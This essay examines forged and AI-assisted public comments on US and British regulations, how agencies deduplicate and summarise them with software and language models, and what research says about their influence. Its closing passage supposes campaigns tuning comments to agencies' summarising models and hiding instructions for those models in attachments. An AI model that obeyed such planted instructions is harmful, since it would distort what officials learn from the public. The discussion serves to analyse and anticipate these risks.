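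Counts of the fakes differ. Antell puts the number at nearly 18 million, which would leave about 4 million comments instead of 800,000. The gap may come from form letters, since a filter that removes repeated text also removes comments from people who willingly signed one. She describes the fakes as the broadband industry's work, but fakes appeared on both sides of the question, some in the names of dead people. The commission went ahead with the repeal.

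Researchers could find the 2017 fakes because their wording was repetitive. In 2019 Max Weiss, a senior at Harvard College, tested fakes without that repetition. He used a text generator based on OpenAI's technology to write more than a thousand comments of 75 to 100 words on a proposed Medicaid waiver in Idaho. Most opposed the waiver, and some described family experiences that the software had invented. A federal website accepted them, and they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments on the proposal before Weiss withdrew them. He concluded that people could not tell them from the other comments by reading them.

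Weiss showed that the method worked but did not show that anyone else was using it. Most of the campaigns that reporters have exposed since then were cruder than his, but this is weak evidence that campaigns like his are rare, because crude ones are the easiest to expose.

### The gas-appliance rules in Southern California

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on two rules for gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set manufacturers a target of raising electric heat pumps to 30% of their heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and charged them $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma. An agenda item usually draws only a handful of comments,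 but the agency received more than 20,000 messages opposing the rules before the vote. The board rejected them 7 to 5.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick to generate the messages. He took credit for the result in a sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. He said he had needed "real emails from real voters" quickly, and that CiviClick guaranteed its results and met its targets early. When the agency amended the proposal and staff objected that people were commenting on the old version, the campaign started again and produced three times as many messages as before. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, said the firm had contacted more than half a million people from its own database of advocates. The response rate was therefore roughly:

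20,000 messages / 500,000 people contacted = 4%

The share of people who responded was probably lower, because the total counts people twice if they wrote in both rounds. If the 20,000 messages cover both rounds, about 5,000 came in the first and 15,000 in the second. If everyone from the first round wrote again, 15,000 people took part, or 3% of those contacted.

The board saw the messages it received but didn't know how many people the campaign had asked. The city official who receives three favourable studies and never hears about the other seven has a similar problem. A low response rate doesn't suggest forgery. It also doesn't mean that the other 480,000 people liked the rules, since many of them probably never opened the campaign's message.

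The people who did respond may also have been given a poor description of the rules. In the interview, Klink said one of the rules was for air conditioners, but they covered furnaces and water heaters. At the board's meeting, some opponents called the rules a mandate. Officials said this was wrong because people could still have bought gas appliances.

### What five replies can show

Agency staff became suspicious of the messages. One message thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his staff had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that others came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. A shared address doesn't prove forgery, since a platform might send real people's messages through its own account, so the agency's cybersecurity team wrote to 172 of the people named. Of the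 five who answered, two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

It would be easy to conclude that 60% of the messages were forged, but five replies are far too few. Suppose that a share p of the people named would deny writing, and that the five who replied were a random sample. The chance of at least three denials is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p were only 15%, the chance of three or more denials would be about 2.7%. If p were 95%, the chance of three or fewer would be about 2.3%. A 95% confidence interval leaves out values of p that give less than about a 2.5% chance of a count at least this high, or of one at least this low, so here it runs from roughly 15% to 95%. For 20,000 messages, that is 3,000 to 19,000 forgeries.

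Even this range is too narrow, because the five people were not a random sample. Someone who has just learned that a stranger used her name may be more likely to reply than someone who remembers clicking a button. But she may also mistake the agency's email for spam and delete it. Without assumptions about the 167 people who did not reply, the share of the 172 who would deny writing their comments could be anywhere from 2% to 99%. Some of the denials could also be mistaken, since people forget forms they filled in months ago.

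A larger check with 60 denials in 100 random replies would have narrowed the interval to between 50% and 70%. But at the reply rate the agency got, it would have had to contact about 3,400 people to get that many replies, and the people who chose to reply might still not have been representative. CiviClick could probably do more to settle the matter by giving an independent auditor its records of who opened the page, what text they saw and whether they pressed the button.

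The agency correctly said that it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch. But it doesn't need a rate to take the three denials seriously, because three people told a public body that messages in their names were not theirs.

### AI, money and the vote

The Los Angeles Times first reported the story in February 2026, using public records. Government Technology also ran the report, as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. That headline goes further than the article, which reported that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. It was reasonable to suspect AI because CiviClick had called itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Clevinger later told the newspaper and Takemura that his firm had not used its AI tools in this campaign, although it offers them to clients for personalising messages. He had earlier boasted of "personalized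 1-to-1 messages" in place of form letters. People can personalise messages without AI, so the two statements don't contradict each other, but nobody outside the firm has confirmed either.

The sponsor is also unknown. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid or how much. Clevinger said that Klink had "raised the money" and referred to a client without naming one. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm with more than 100 clients. One of them is Sempra, whose subsidiary, the Southern California Gas Company, publicly opposed the rules. An investigator could start with this connection, but it doesn't show that Sempra or the gas company paid for the messages.

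Klink said that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference". He and CiviClick both had a commercial reason to say so. The rules' supporters also have a reason to agree, because a vote that rested on forged messages would be easier to reopen. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the messages almost certainly influenced the board. But board members had other reasons to hesitate. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023, and a US attorney had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, where many opponents worried about the cost. If one member had changed sides, the vote would have been a tie, so a small influence from the messages, or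 from anything else, could have decided it.

Klink defended the campaign in a statement to the newspaper, saying that the agency had done a poor job of telling millions of people what the rules would cost them, and that CiviClick had informed them and made it easy to contact the board. This is a good defence if the senders agreed to what they sent, because few people follow a regional air agency and a rule that affects about 10 million appliances deserves more than a handful of comments. But it doesn't explain why three people said they had written nothing.

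Twenty-two state and local elected officials asked the attorney general and four district attorneys in March 2026 to investigate this campaign and another in the Bay Area, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). The text is a press release in which the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, calls the 20,000 comments "AI-generated" without qualification. When Takemura reported on the case that month, no formal investigation had begun. The agency was considering checking the messages more aggressively and setting up a secure portal for future comments, and a state senator had introduced a bill on AI-generated comments.

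### Refineries, a pipeline and a solar farm

The evidence of impersonation is stronger in the Bay Area, although the campaign was much smaller. The Common Sense Coalition, an industry group, used a platform called Speak4 to email board members of the regional air district while they were considering pollution rules. The Bay Area Council, a business association whose members include Chevron and Phillips 66, backed the coalition, according to the Sierra Club (2026). The San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’* reported that residents denied sending the emails, and the newspaper confirmed at least ten denials. An opinion piece by clean-air advocates on ArcaMax put the whole campaign at "dozens of comments", so ten is a large part of it. Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but none of this shows that AI wrote the emails.

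In North Carolina, the consent behind a mass email campaign seems to have been too general. The energy company Williams wanted Forsyth County's commissioners to support an expansion of its Transco gas pipeline, and the commissioners received hundreds of nearly identical emails in favour. Commissioner Dan Besse opened one from a sender called "sexdemon". When two commissioners replied to some of the emails, constituents answered that they hadn't sent them and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about, according to SEJ's *How Mass Emails Eroded Support For A North Carolina Pipeline*, a summary of an E&E News report.

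The campaign, which also used CiviClick, argued that people had sent the emails themselves from a landing page and could check the draft first. But the Carolina Political Review (2025) reports that a Williams employee said only that the company had engaged groups whose members had opted in because they supported energy infrastructure. When the commissioners pressed him, he did not confirm that each sender had agreed to the particular message. Someone can favour reliable energy and still oppose 24 miles of new pipe. If the company treated general support for energy infrastructure as permission to send a message backing the pipeline, people who had "opted in" could honestly deny writing it.

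The commissioners went on to oppose the project unanimously in August 2025, according to the Sierra Club's *Forsyth County Passes Resolution Opposing Transco's Proposed Southeast Supply Enhancement Project* (2025). E&E News suggested that the emails may have backfired. In their resolution, the commissioners asked federal regulators to study the pipeline's risks and the alternatives to it, which they might have wanted even without the emails.

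The developer of Crossroads Solar, a proposed solar farm in Morrow County, Ohio, found 34 public comments whose writers had apparently given false names or falsely claimed to live in the county. All 34 opposed the project. For Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026), the reporter looked up each name in voter records and an online directory, and could place only one of them in the stated town. An email to that person bounced. Such databases miss some real people, including many who have recently moved, but they would not normally miss 33 out of 34. There is no sign that anyone used AI in this case, and comments can be forged without it.

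The developer then removed the false, anonymous and duplicate comments and calculated that 78% of the remaining commenters supported the solar farm. That figure deserves caution because removing the anonymous comments favoured the developer. Dozens of them opposed the project, and some may have come from residents who didn't want to quarrel with their neighbours. Even by the developer's count, support in the three affected townships was only 44%. The Ohio Power Siting Board refused the permit in March 2026, citing opposition from local governments and residents. Kowalski, in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*, writes that the board acknowledged the doubts about the comments but said that there was substantial opposition without them.

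In an earlier Ohio case, on the other side of the energy debate, a reporter found in 2023 that dozens of people had never submitted the comments in favour of fracking in state parks that appeared under their names. *Ohio Oil and Gas Land Management Commission must remove deceptive letters* (Becker, Grim and colleagues, 2024) called for the state to take the comments off its website.

A resident who pays Objector, the British planning-objection service, for a letter and signs it has plainly agreed to object, even if software found her arguments. The concern here is instead that many more people will object to many more schemes, a drawback of making a public right easier to use. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes an unnamed British service, probably Objector, as automatically sending a person's comment to every project under review. If that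 description is accurate, a resident could be objecting to buildings she has never heard of, and her consent would be as weak as that of the people in North Carolina.

### How reporters found 2,072 matching comments

In the summer of 2026 the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, took comments on a proposal to make transgender gun buyers give the sex they were assigned at birth on the purchase form, even if it conflicted with their identity documents. By 20 July only 5.1% of the comments supported the proposal, but within 72 hours that share had risen to 54%. Assigned Media's *Trump’s proposed anti-trans gun rule suddenly had thousands of new supporters* reported that 96% of the supportive comments showed signs of being machine-generated.

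The reporters noticed that the new comments followed one formula. Each began with a phrase such as "I applaud" or "I stand behind", followed by "this", an adjective or two such as "commonsense", and a word for the rule. Some ended by asking the agency to adopt it. A 60-line script found 2,072 exact matches, and the reporters counted another ten close ones. They then read the remaining comments and sorted them by position. Fewer than 100 supported the rule.

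An ordinary supporter could write "I support this common-sense rule", so a matching phrase does not prove that a comment is fake. The frequencies are better evidence. After the first few comments, each opening phrase appeared between 145 and 150 times, and each closing phrase between 343 and 347 times. People who choose their own words, or pick from a list of templates, don't use each phrase almost equally often. Erin Palette of Pink Pistols, an LGBT gun group, had given opponents of the rule nine templates and told them to reword whichever they used. The comments based on these templates had stray spaces and other human irregularities, and some templates were much more popular than others.

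Assigned Media compares the process to rolling dice, but the counts are too even for that. With 2,072 comments and about 148 for each opening, there must have been about 14 openings. If a program had chosen among them at random, the typical variation in each count would have been:

√(2,072 × 1/14 × 13/14) ≈ 12

If the openings had been chosen at random, the most common one would have appeared in about 40 more comments than the rarest. The actual difference was five, so whatever produced the comments seems to have worked through the list of openings in order.

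Assigned Media says it can't rule out an innocent explanation, in which a campaign group might have given real people a text generator. The even counts limit how this could have worked. If a generator had handed out phrases in turn and many people had then decided not to send their comment, the counts would have become uneven. So either one program both wrote and submitted the comments, or the generator assigned the text when people pressed a button. In the second case, thousands of consenting supporters could still be behind the comments.

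Impersonation can be checked only through the names, since every comment gave a full name and none gave a town or postcode. Many of the unusual names appeared mainly in online obituaries, as either the deceased or a relative. Others matched living people, including a bank executive in Texas and a software consultant in Seattle, and the reporters contacted some of them. A few clear denials would establish impersonation in those cases, as in the Bay Area, but not for all 2,072.

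The article's headline claim that most of the new supporters "were bots" is stronger than the evidence allows. Comments can also be "machine-generated" without a language model, for example by filling blanks from a list of synonyms, the technique used in 2017. The script found these comments because they were so uniform, and it would have missed text as varied as Weiss's. Its results are therefore little evidence of how many of the other comments, on either side, had help from AI.

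### The grants rule and the 500,000 comments

Scientific societies ran a campaign that same summer that was much more open about who was behind it and which side they were on. On 29 May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule that would require political appointees to review federal grants, including research grants, before agencies award them. The American Physical Society, the American Geophysical Union (AGU) and the group Stand Up for Science offered online tools to help people comment. Eos, AGU's magazine, told readers that AGU opposed the rule and invited them to join more than 1,000 others who had used its page.

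In *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) used a language model to sort the roughly 51,000 comments that OMB had posted by 9 July. About 94% opposed the rule, and 16% of all comments were form letters. About one in eight opposing comments came from a form-letter campaign, while a single form letter accounted for nearly nine in ten supportive comments.

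Marcum and Haddad conclude that the opposition was "overwhelmingly grassroots rather than orchestrated", but their method can't fully support this. They identified campaigns by looking for nearly identical text, so they would count a comment as independent if someone wrote it with a society's tool and changed it a little. At most, then, people wrote 84% of the comments independently, which is the share outside the form letters. The supporters' form letter also deserves some weight, because someone who signs a text she agrees with has given an opinion. Both sides organised, and nothing in the analysis suggests that either used people's names without asking.

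The number of comments caused more trouble than their wording. Eos reported 341,699 comments when the comment period closed, and news organisations, including The New York Times, later reported 500,000. If the later figure was right, OMB had posted only about a tenth of the comments. Marcum and Haddad had written that more than 200,000 were waiting to be published.

Most of the missing comments probably never existed. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) explains the flaw in regulations.gov, the website that most federal agencies use. Someone who attached a file could state how many people or organisations it represented, and the website added that number to its count of comments received. To demonstrate this, the analysts picked a public lands notice with 310 comments and submitted one file, stating that it represented 999,999 entities. The next day the website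 displayed more than a million comments, of which it had posted 301. The analysts also compared when OMB had received and posted comments on the grants rule, and found no sign of a backlog of 450,000.

Nobody has shown that anyone inflated the grants count on purpose. A society that uploads a petition with 50,000 signatures and enters "50,000" has answered the question honestly. The problem was that the public total mixed submissions with signatures, with almost no indication that it did. Marcum and Paine (2026) report in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the government has since closed the loophole.

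The mistake was easy to make because large totals have become more common. Marcum and Paine counted the comments that agencies had published on regulations.gov and found an average of about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. A few very large dockets account for much of this, and dockets with more than 100,000 comments are still rare. Most of the growth came before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't be the main cause.

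One researcher who replied to the analysts' post thought they had drawn the wrong lesson. He had audited every file from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and found inflated numbers only from groups that weren't legitimate. He argued that established organisations don't want an agency to catch them lying, and proposed letting them upload their members' comments in bulk under a tax number. Otherwise, he argued, they will send each supporter to the website separately, and officials will have to process thousands of comments that "add nothing beyond a number to the tally".

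## How agencies and legislatures handle what they receive

An agency that receives 50,000 copies of one letter has to answer its argument only once. Most of the work is recognising the copies and finding the few letters that contain something different. Federal agencies have long used software for this and are now trying language models. These models can usually identify whether a commenter supports a rule, but they often give conflicting accounts of the commenter's reasons. Legislators' offices have no comparable procedure and no duty to answer.

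### Sorting a docket

Agency staff first have to make every comment searchable by software. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, collected 786,197 comments sent to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 2010 and 2022, and 56.8% of them had no text outside an attached file. A tool that reads only the web form would miss these, including many submissions from organisations.

Staff then set the duplicates aside, split the remaining comments into separate points and group the points by issue. They summarise each group and answer it in the introduction to the final rule. Spangher and colleagues reproduce an example from 2017, when the EPA answered requests to move a duty under its renewable fuel programme from refiners and importers to companies further down the supply chain. Some commenters wanted the duty to fall on "position holders", the companies that own fuel stored at a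 terminal. The EPA replied that the law puts the duty on refineries, importers or blenders, and that position holders are none of these. It would presumably have given the same answer if another thousand comments had asked for the same change.

Many comments get no traceable response. Spangher and colleagues' software linked about 18% of the comments it examined to a response. When each set of near-identical comments was counted once, the share with a response ranged from about 27% to 87%, depending on the agency. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. In most other cases, they acknowledged the comment without taking a position, or their position was unclear.

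At least seven federal agencies report using AI for some of this work. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the tools. The Justice Department's Docketscope looks for duplicate and computer-generated comments, groups comments by topic and picks out arguments that the law requires an agency to consider. The Energy Department's PermitAI extracts points from comments on environmental reviews. Agencies usually access language models through cloud services that have passed a federal security certification, which doesn't test whether a model summarises comments accurately or fairly.

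### How software finds copies

Suppose Quiet Mornings gives its supporters this letter:

> Petrol leaf blowers wake my family every morning. Please ban them this year.

One supporter adds "Dear council" at the start and sends it. Another asks an assistant to reword it, and gets this:

> Every morning, petrol leaf blowers wake our household. Please outlaw them before winter.

A common way to compare letters is to cut each one into overlapping runs of three words, such as "petrol leaf blowers" and "leaf blowers wake". The software then works out what share of all the different runs appears in both letters:

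overlap = runs in both letters ÷ different runs in the two letters together

| Compared with the original | Runs in both | Different runs in total | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with a greeting added | 11 | 13 | 0.85 |
| Reworded letter | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |

If the agency treats any letter with an overlap above 0.8 as a copy, it will group the first supporter's letter with the original and count the second supporter's as a new comment, although both sent the group's argument.

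Checking every pair of 20,000 letters would take almost 200 million comparisons. A method called MinHash avoids this by putting all the runs in a random order and recording only which of each letter's runs comes first. For the original and the letter with a greeting, each of the 13 different runs is equally likely to come first. The two records match if the first run is one of the 11 that both letters contain, so the chance of a match is 11/13, the same as the overlap. With 100 random orders, these two letters should match about 85 times, and the original and the reworded letter about 10 times. The software can then closely compare only the letters whose records match often.

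Spangher and colleagues used MinHash, which detects near-duplicate text, to sort 10.79 million comments from regulations.gov, the main federal comment website, into 7.94 million groups. Of these groups, 98.7% contained a single comment, but 424 groups of at least 1,000 comments held 20.3% of all the comments. The largest group was a form letter with about 98,000 copies, sent to the Interior Department's 2017 review of national monuments. The researchers warn that the method misses reworded copies, making campaigns look smaller and independent commenters look more numerous than they are. Max Weiss's thousand generated comments on Idaho's Medicaid waiver could have passed as the work of a thousand individuals.

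Software can compare meanings instead of words, as retrieval does to find relevant passages. That would put all three leaf-blower letters together, but it would also add a letter from a neighbour who made the same complaint without the group's help. This is harmless if the agency only wants to answer the argument, because one reply covers everyone. It becomes a mistake if the agency uses the same clusters to decide who took part in a campaign.

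### What language models make of the arguments

For *When Models Disagree* (2026), Najera, Moon and colleagues had four language models sort 1,260 comments on a US Department of Agriculture proposal about which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. Each model had to label a comment as supporting or opposing the rule and name its main argument in one or two words. The researchers checked the support-or-oppose labels against 150 comments they had classified themselves and found an average accuracy of between 93% and 96%.

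The models agreed much less about the arguments. Across five versions of the prompt, Mistral Medium used an average of 137 different labels for them, while GPT-5.4 used 237. An official might conclude from Mistral Medium's list that the public had a few main concerns, and from GPT-5.4's that opinion was scattered. Some of the difference is only vocabulary, since one model may write "cost" where another writes "expense". Still, changing the model altered the list more than rewording the prompt did. An agency that tested the models only on support and opposition would have found all four about equally good.

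The researchers also gave the models a list of 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up for the same comments. The widest disagreements disappeared, but Najera and colleagues argue that the list hid them without resolving them. A shopkeeper might write that the rule would cost too much and leave her neighbourhood with nowhere to buy food. If the form allows only one category per comment, the count omits one of those arguments.

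One proposal is to run several models and have a person read the comments on which they disagree. This would be a sensible use of staff time, but it can't catch an argument that every model misses. In a trial with 40 comments, a human reader labelled each one before seeing the models' labels. When she changed her mind, she often chose a label that none of the models had produced. An agency therefore also needs people to read some of the comments on which the models agree. Overlooking even one argument can have serious consequences if a court later decides that it was significant and the agency never answered it.

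### Whose comments lose more in a summary

Kim and colleagues tested whether models summarise a comment differently depending on who appears to have written it. They took 182 real comments, most on environmental review rules and the rest on a proposal to repeal greenhouse gas standards, and removed any clues about who wrote them. They then added an opening sentence with a name and a job, and signed the comment with the same name. The names suggested different races and genders, and the job was either financial analyst or street vendor. Eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta produced more than 106,000 summaries.

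Only the comment writer's job consistently affected the summaries. When the writer was a street vendor, the summaries preserved less of the comment's meaning, used simpler language and changed its emotional tone. This happened with every model, name and prompt the researchers tried. Gender had no effect. Differences by race were inconsistent and seemed to come from particular names.

The effect may be small for any one comment. The experiment was large enough to detect differences of about 0.04 standard deviations, far too small for a reader to notice in a single summary. But a small loss that always falls on the same people could matter across a docket of 50,000 comments. The experiment tested general models because the agencies' own tools are not open to outsiders, and those tools may do better or worse. The size of the effect varied among different companies' models, so an agency's choice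 of model affects how unequal its summaries will be.

An agency could remove names and jobs from comments before giving them to the model. Neither job in the experiment had any obvious connection to the regulations, so removing it would have lost no useful information. But a gardener writing about leaf blowers knows from her job how long a battery lasts on wet leaves, and a summary that omitted her job would make her evidence look like a guess.

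Spelling and grammar mattered much less. When Kim and colleagues added such mistakes to weaker comments, the summaries hardly changed. Better-written comments did get different summaries, but because their arguments had more substance. A commenter who uses an assistant only to correct her spelling may make a better impression on a human reader without improving the agency model's summary of her comment.

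A comment's position in the docket can also affect how well an AI summary represents it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that when a model received a whole European Parliament debate at once, its summary under-represented the people who spoke in the middle. A more structured method largely fixed this, but speakers of languages for which models have less training data still got less faithful summaries, even when the model worked from the Parliament's official translations. Dockets differ from debates, but a model that reads hundreds of comments in one request could also under-represent those in the middle. Staff could check for this by shuffling the comments and summarizing them again.

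### Do numbers influence an agency?

By Marcum and Paine's count, regulations.gov published about 33 times as many comments a year in 2016–2025 as in 2000–2007. The increase came from very large organised responses becoming more common, not from agencies opening proportionally more dockets. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read public comments as federal employees, add that a high total can hide the few comments containing information an agency could use.

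The law gives agencies no reason to count comments, but officials may still notice when 90% of a docket opposes them. Researchers disagree about how much difference this makes. According to Tran and colleagues' literature review, Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content, and that businesses have disproportionate influence. Other research in the review found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules.

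In a survey of 115 people who used to work on regulation at the EPA, also in Tran and colleagues' review, respondents mostly said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Officials could be expected to tell a researcher this, so evidence of what they did is more useful. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examined comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission between 2010 and 2022. The commission was no more responsive to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to others, but it responded more to better comments. Since a committee chair's rank didn't make the commission more responsive, a large number of form letters may not either.

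### What changes in the text of a rule

DOCKET, Spangher and colleagues' collection of 42.3 million comments, provides the largest test of whether commenters change rules. Agencies directly adopted commenters' wording 11 to 26% of the time, but this is not the share of comments that changed a rule.

The researchers sampled 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a comment and a final-rule provision that software had matched to it. The agency used specific wording from the comment in 13.8% of the pairs, addressed the commenter's concern in its own words in 15.8%, and rejected the suggestion in 35.4%. The rest shared only a topic. Agencies used a comment's wording more often in provisions that were new in the final rule (26.0% of 200 pairs) than in provisions they had changed since the proposal (10.8% of 800 pairs).

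The percentages describe a small and favourable part of the collection. The sample leaves out comments on provisions that stayed the same and those that the software could not match to anything in a final rule. The software extracted 13.6 million separate claims from the comments it could read, and linked at most 3.6% of them to a final provision. The matching also excluded the Federal Communications Commission, which received 30.6 million of the 42.3 million comments.

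One of the strongest cases shows why even matching words need interpretation. The Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted area in which military or other activity could close the airspace on any weekday. A commenter objected that the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, so temporary closures would be enough. The final rule kept the restricted area, against the commenter's main request, but limited its use to 36 days a year. The agency may already have known that number. A human check confirmed 80% of the 51 cases that the software had labelled as direct borrowing, but no check of wording can establish where an agency got an idea.

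Fan and Yao broke 29 EPA proposals into 12,243 separate obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, and used a language model to find which comments addressed each one. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five comments had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others.

This apparent effect of comment volume mostly disappears when one compares obligations within the same proposal. The odds of revision were then 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, with a margin of error from 0.83 to 2.87, so there may be no effect. Proposals that attract many comments may be the ones the EPA was already going to change most. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference. The EPA revised 62.3% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, though some obligations had both and were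 counted in each group.

The analysed comments addressed only 684 of the 12,243 obligations, while the EPA revised about 6,300. Even if it revised all 684, about 89% of its revisions were to obligations that no analysed comment had discussed. The audit could cover only about a third of the comments in these dockets, mainly because of the attachments, so the true share is probably lower. But lawsuits, White House review and the agency's own reconsideration must account for many of the changes.

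Fan and Yao also found that, among heavily discussed obligations, organisations made up most of the commenters on 87% of those where the EPA made only editorial changes and 57% of those where it made substantive ones. This hardly fits the idea that organisations write the rules, but the finding rests on just 15 editorial changes, and the researchers had to guess from comment titles which comments came from organisations.

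Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. As Tran and colleagues summarise the results, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this because a citation protects them in court, by proving that officials considered the argument, and leaves them free to do what they wanted.

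These results are more compatible than they first appear, because the studies sampled differently. Spangher and colleagues sampled provisions that had changed, where one would expect the most influence. Love started from comments that agencies chose to mention, including many they mentioned only to dismiss. In both studies some commenters did get a change, and none of this research suggests that an extra thousand copies of a letter would have helped them. An advocacy group would probably do better to use an AI assistant to find one provision nobody else has read and propose a replacement sentence.

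### Elected boards

A city council can count letters. Its members have to win elections, and they rarely have to write a reasoned answer to each argument. This would help explain Duck's observation that objections carry political weight with British councillors even when the arguments are weak.

The evidence is mixed, though, and comes from only a few cases. The air board in Southern California rejected the gas-appliance rules by two votes after receiving more than 20,000 messages against them, but its members had other reasons to hesitate. Forsyth County's commissioners received hundreds of emails in favour of a pipeline and voted unanimously against it, after constituents denied sending some of them. The number of messages may sway an elected official only as long as she believes they come from voters. She therefore has more reason than a federal agency to find out who sent them, but usually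 fewer staff to do it.

### Letters to legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators treat AI-written letters differently from human-written ones. In a 2020 field experiment, reported in *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), they emailed more than 32,000 letters to about 7,000 US state legislators. Politically active students wrote some of the letters and GPT-3 wrote the others. The letters covered gun control, health policy, education, reproductive rights, policing and taxes, with left-wing and right-wing versions for each subject.

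Legislators' offices answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the AI letters. The two rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy, and offices answered the AI letters slightly more often on education, so the overall gap came from the other subjects.

The gap of about two points may mean that some offices noticed something odd, or that GPT-3 sometimes wrote a worse letter. Current models write far better, so the gap would probably be smaller today. But a reply is a weak measure of influence, because an aide can send a standard answer without telling the legislator. The experiment did not measure whether anyone changed a vote. It did show that offices spent time on letters no constituent had written, which is a harm in itself.

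The 2026 reports of faulty bill drafts, and of chatbot text left in Representative Luna's amendment summary, show that congressional offices now use the same tools for their own writing. The reports don't establish how many offices also use chatbots to read their mail. If an office did, outsiders would have little chance of checking the results, because nobody publishes an aide's summary of the week's letters. An agency's summary of comments, by contrast, appears in the final rule, where a commenter can see that it left out her comment and a court can ask why.

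### Who gains a voice

The best argument for AI drafting is that official procedures favour people who can write in an official style. Spangher and colleagues found that law firms make mainly legal arguments and businesses mainly economic ones, the kinds agencies are under most pressure to answer. Individuals submitted about 7.7 million of the comments they analysed, compared with roughly 164,000 from industry, but individuals' concerns were spread over many subjects and fewer than one in ten of their comments was technical.

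*Whose Voice Counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) provides direct evidence that AI helps people write public comments. Participants in its survey experiment drafted comments with and without a language model. At every level of education, the model made writing easier, and the comments written with it received higher quality ratings. This could help someone with little schooling avoid being dismissed on an official's first impression.

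However, the model did not help people understand the policy, and education remained the best predictor of who did. A participant could therefore write a better comment without understanding the rule any better. A general assistant may then leave her with a well-written comment that is mistaken, while a mission-tuned one gives her the sponsor's account of the rule, which she has little basis for questioning.

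Fan and Yao argue in their audit that people without resources lose influence early, when someone has to find the obligation that affects them in a long proposal and understand what it requires. An assistant could also help with this, doing the work for a small group in an evening. More than 90% of the obligations in the audit attracted no comment, so a newcomer would have many to choose from. Nobody has yet shown that groups with such a tool get more changes made to proposals.

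AI assistance may also change what people ask for. The language models in Spangher and colleagues' benchmark mostly produced procedural points and agreed least with unions. If a warehouse worker's assistant turns her account of an injury into a request for clearer definitions, the agency receives a competent comment that omits the injury.

### Who loses attention

The first objection to AI drafting is that it takes up officials' time. If an official spends two minutes on each letter, 20,000 reworded letters take her about 667 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks. If the letters were exact copies, she would need only the time to run software that groups them, plus two minutes to read one. Rewording shifts work from the campaign to the agency without adding a new argument.

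The evidence that AI-written comments cause agencies to overlook good ones is so far indirect. Comment volumes had grown enormously before ChatGPT was released, and none of the studies here measured this effect. It is plausible because agencies review comments under deadlines. They also can't safely ignore the comments, because a court could overturn the rule over one they missed.

Officials may also stop believing real people. The developer of the Ohio solar farm, for example, dropped anonymous comments from its count along with the false ones. Officials could similarly discount the gardener's polished English letter. There is evidence that people think less of writers who seem to have used AI, but it is unknown how often officials discard genuine letters for this reason.

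The third concern is money. A language model costs nearly the same for everyone, which should help small groups most, but a campaign's reach still depends on expensive resources, such as a list of half a million people to contact, staff to follow amendments, and lawyers to sue if the agency ignores a comment. The 20,000 messages in Southern California depended on a contact list that a residents' group could not have assembled. This suggests that AI will widen the advantage of rich campaigns where officials count letters and narrow it where they weigh arguments. This prediction is based on a few cases, and nobody has tested it.

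### When AI reads what AI wrote

A resident's complaint may soon pass through two language models before an official sees it. One turns her notes into a letter, and the other turns the letter into a line in a summary. If each keeps 80% of her points, and the losses are independent, the official sees 64% of them. Unusual points may be lost more often, since both models tend towards familiar arguments. Spangher and colleagues warn that an agency could receive what "the median lawyer would have said", which it already knew.

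Sponsors would have reason to tailor comments to the models agencies use to summarise them. Anyone can buy these models, so a campaign could draft ten versions of a comment, have the likely models summarise each one, and submit the version that came out best. It could have its supporters mention their more prestigious jobs. It could also hide instructions to the agency's model in an attachment, which these systems are known to be vulnerable to. None of the research here documents a campaign doing any of this to a docket, but it would cost little to try and be hard for an outsider to detect.

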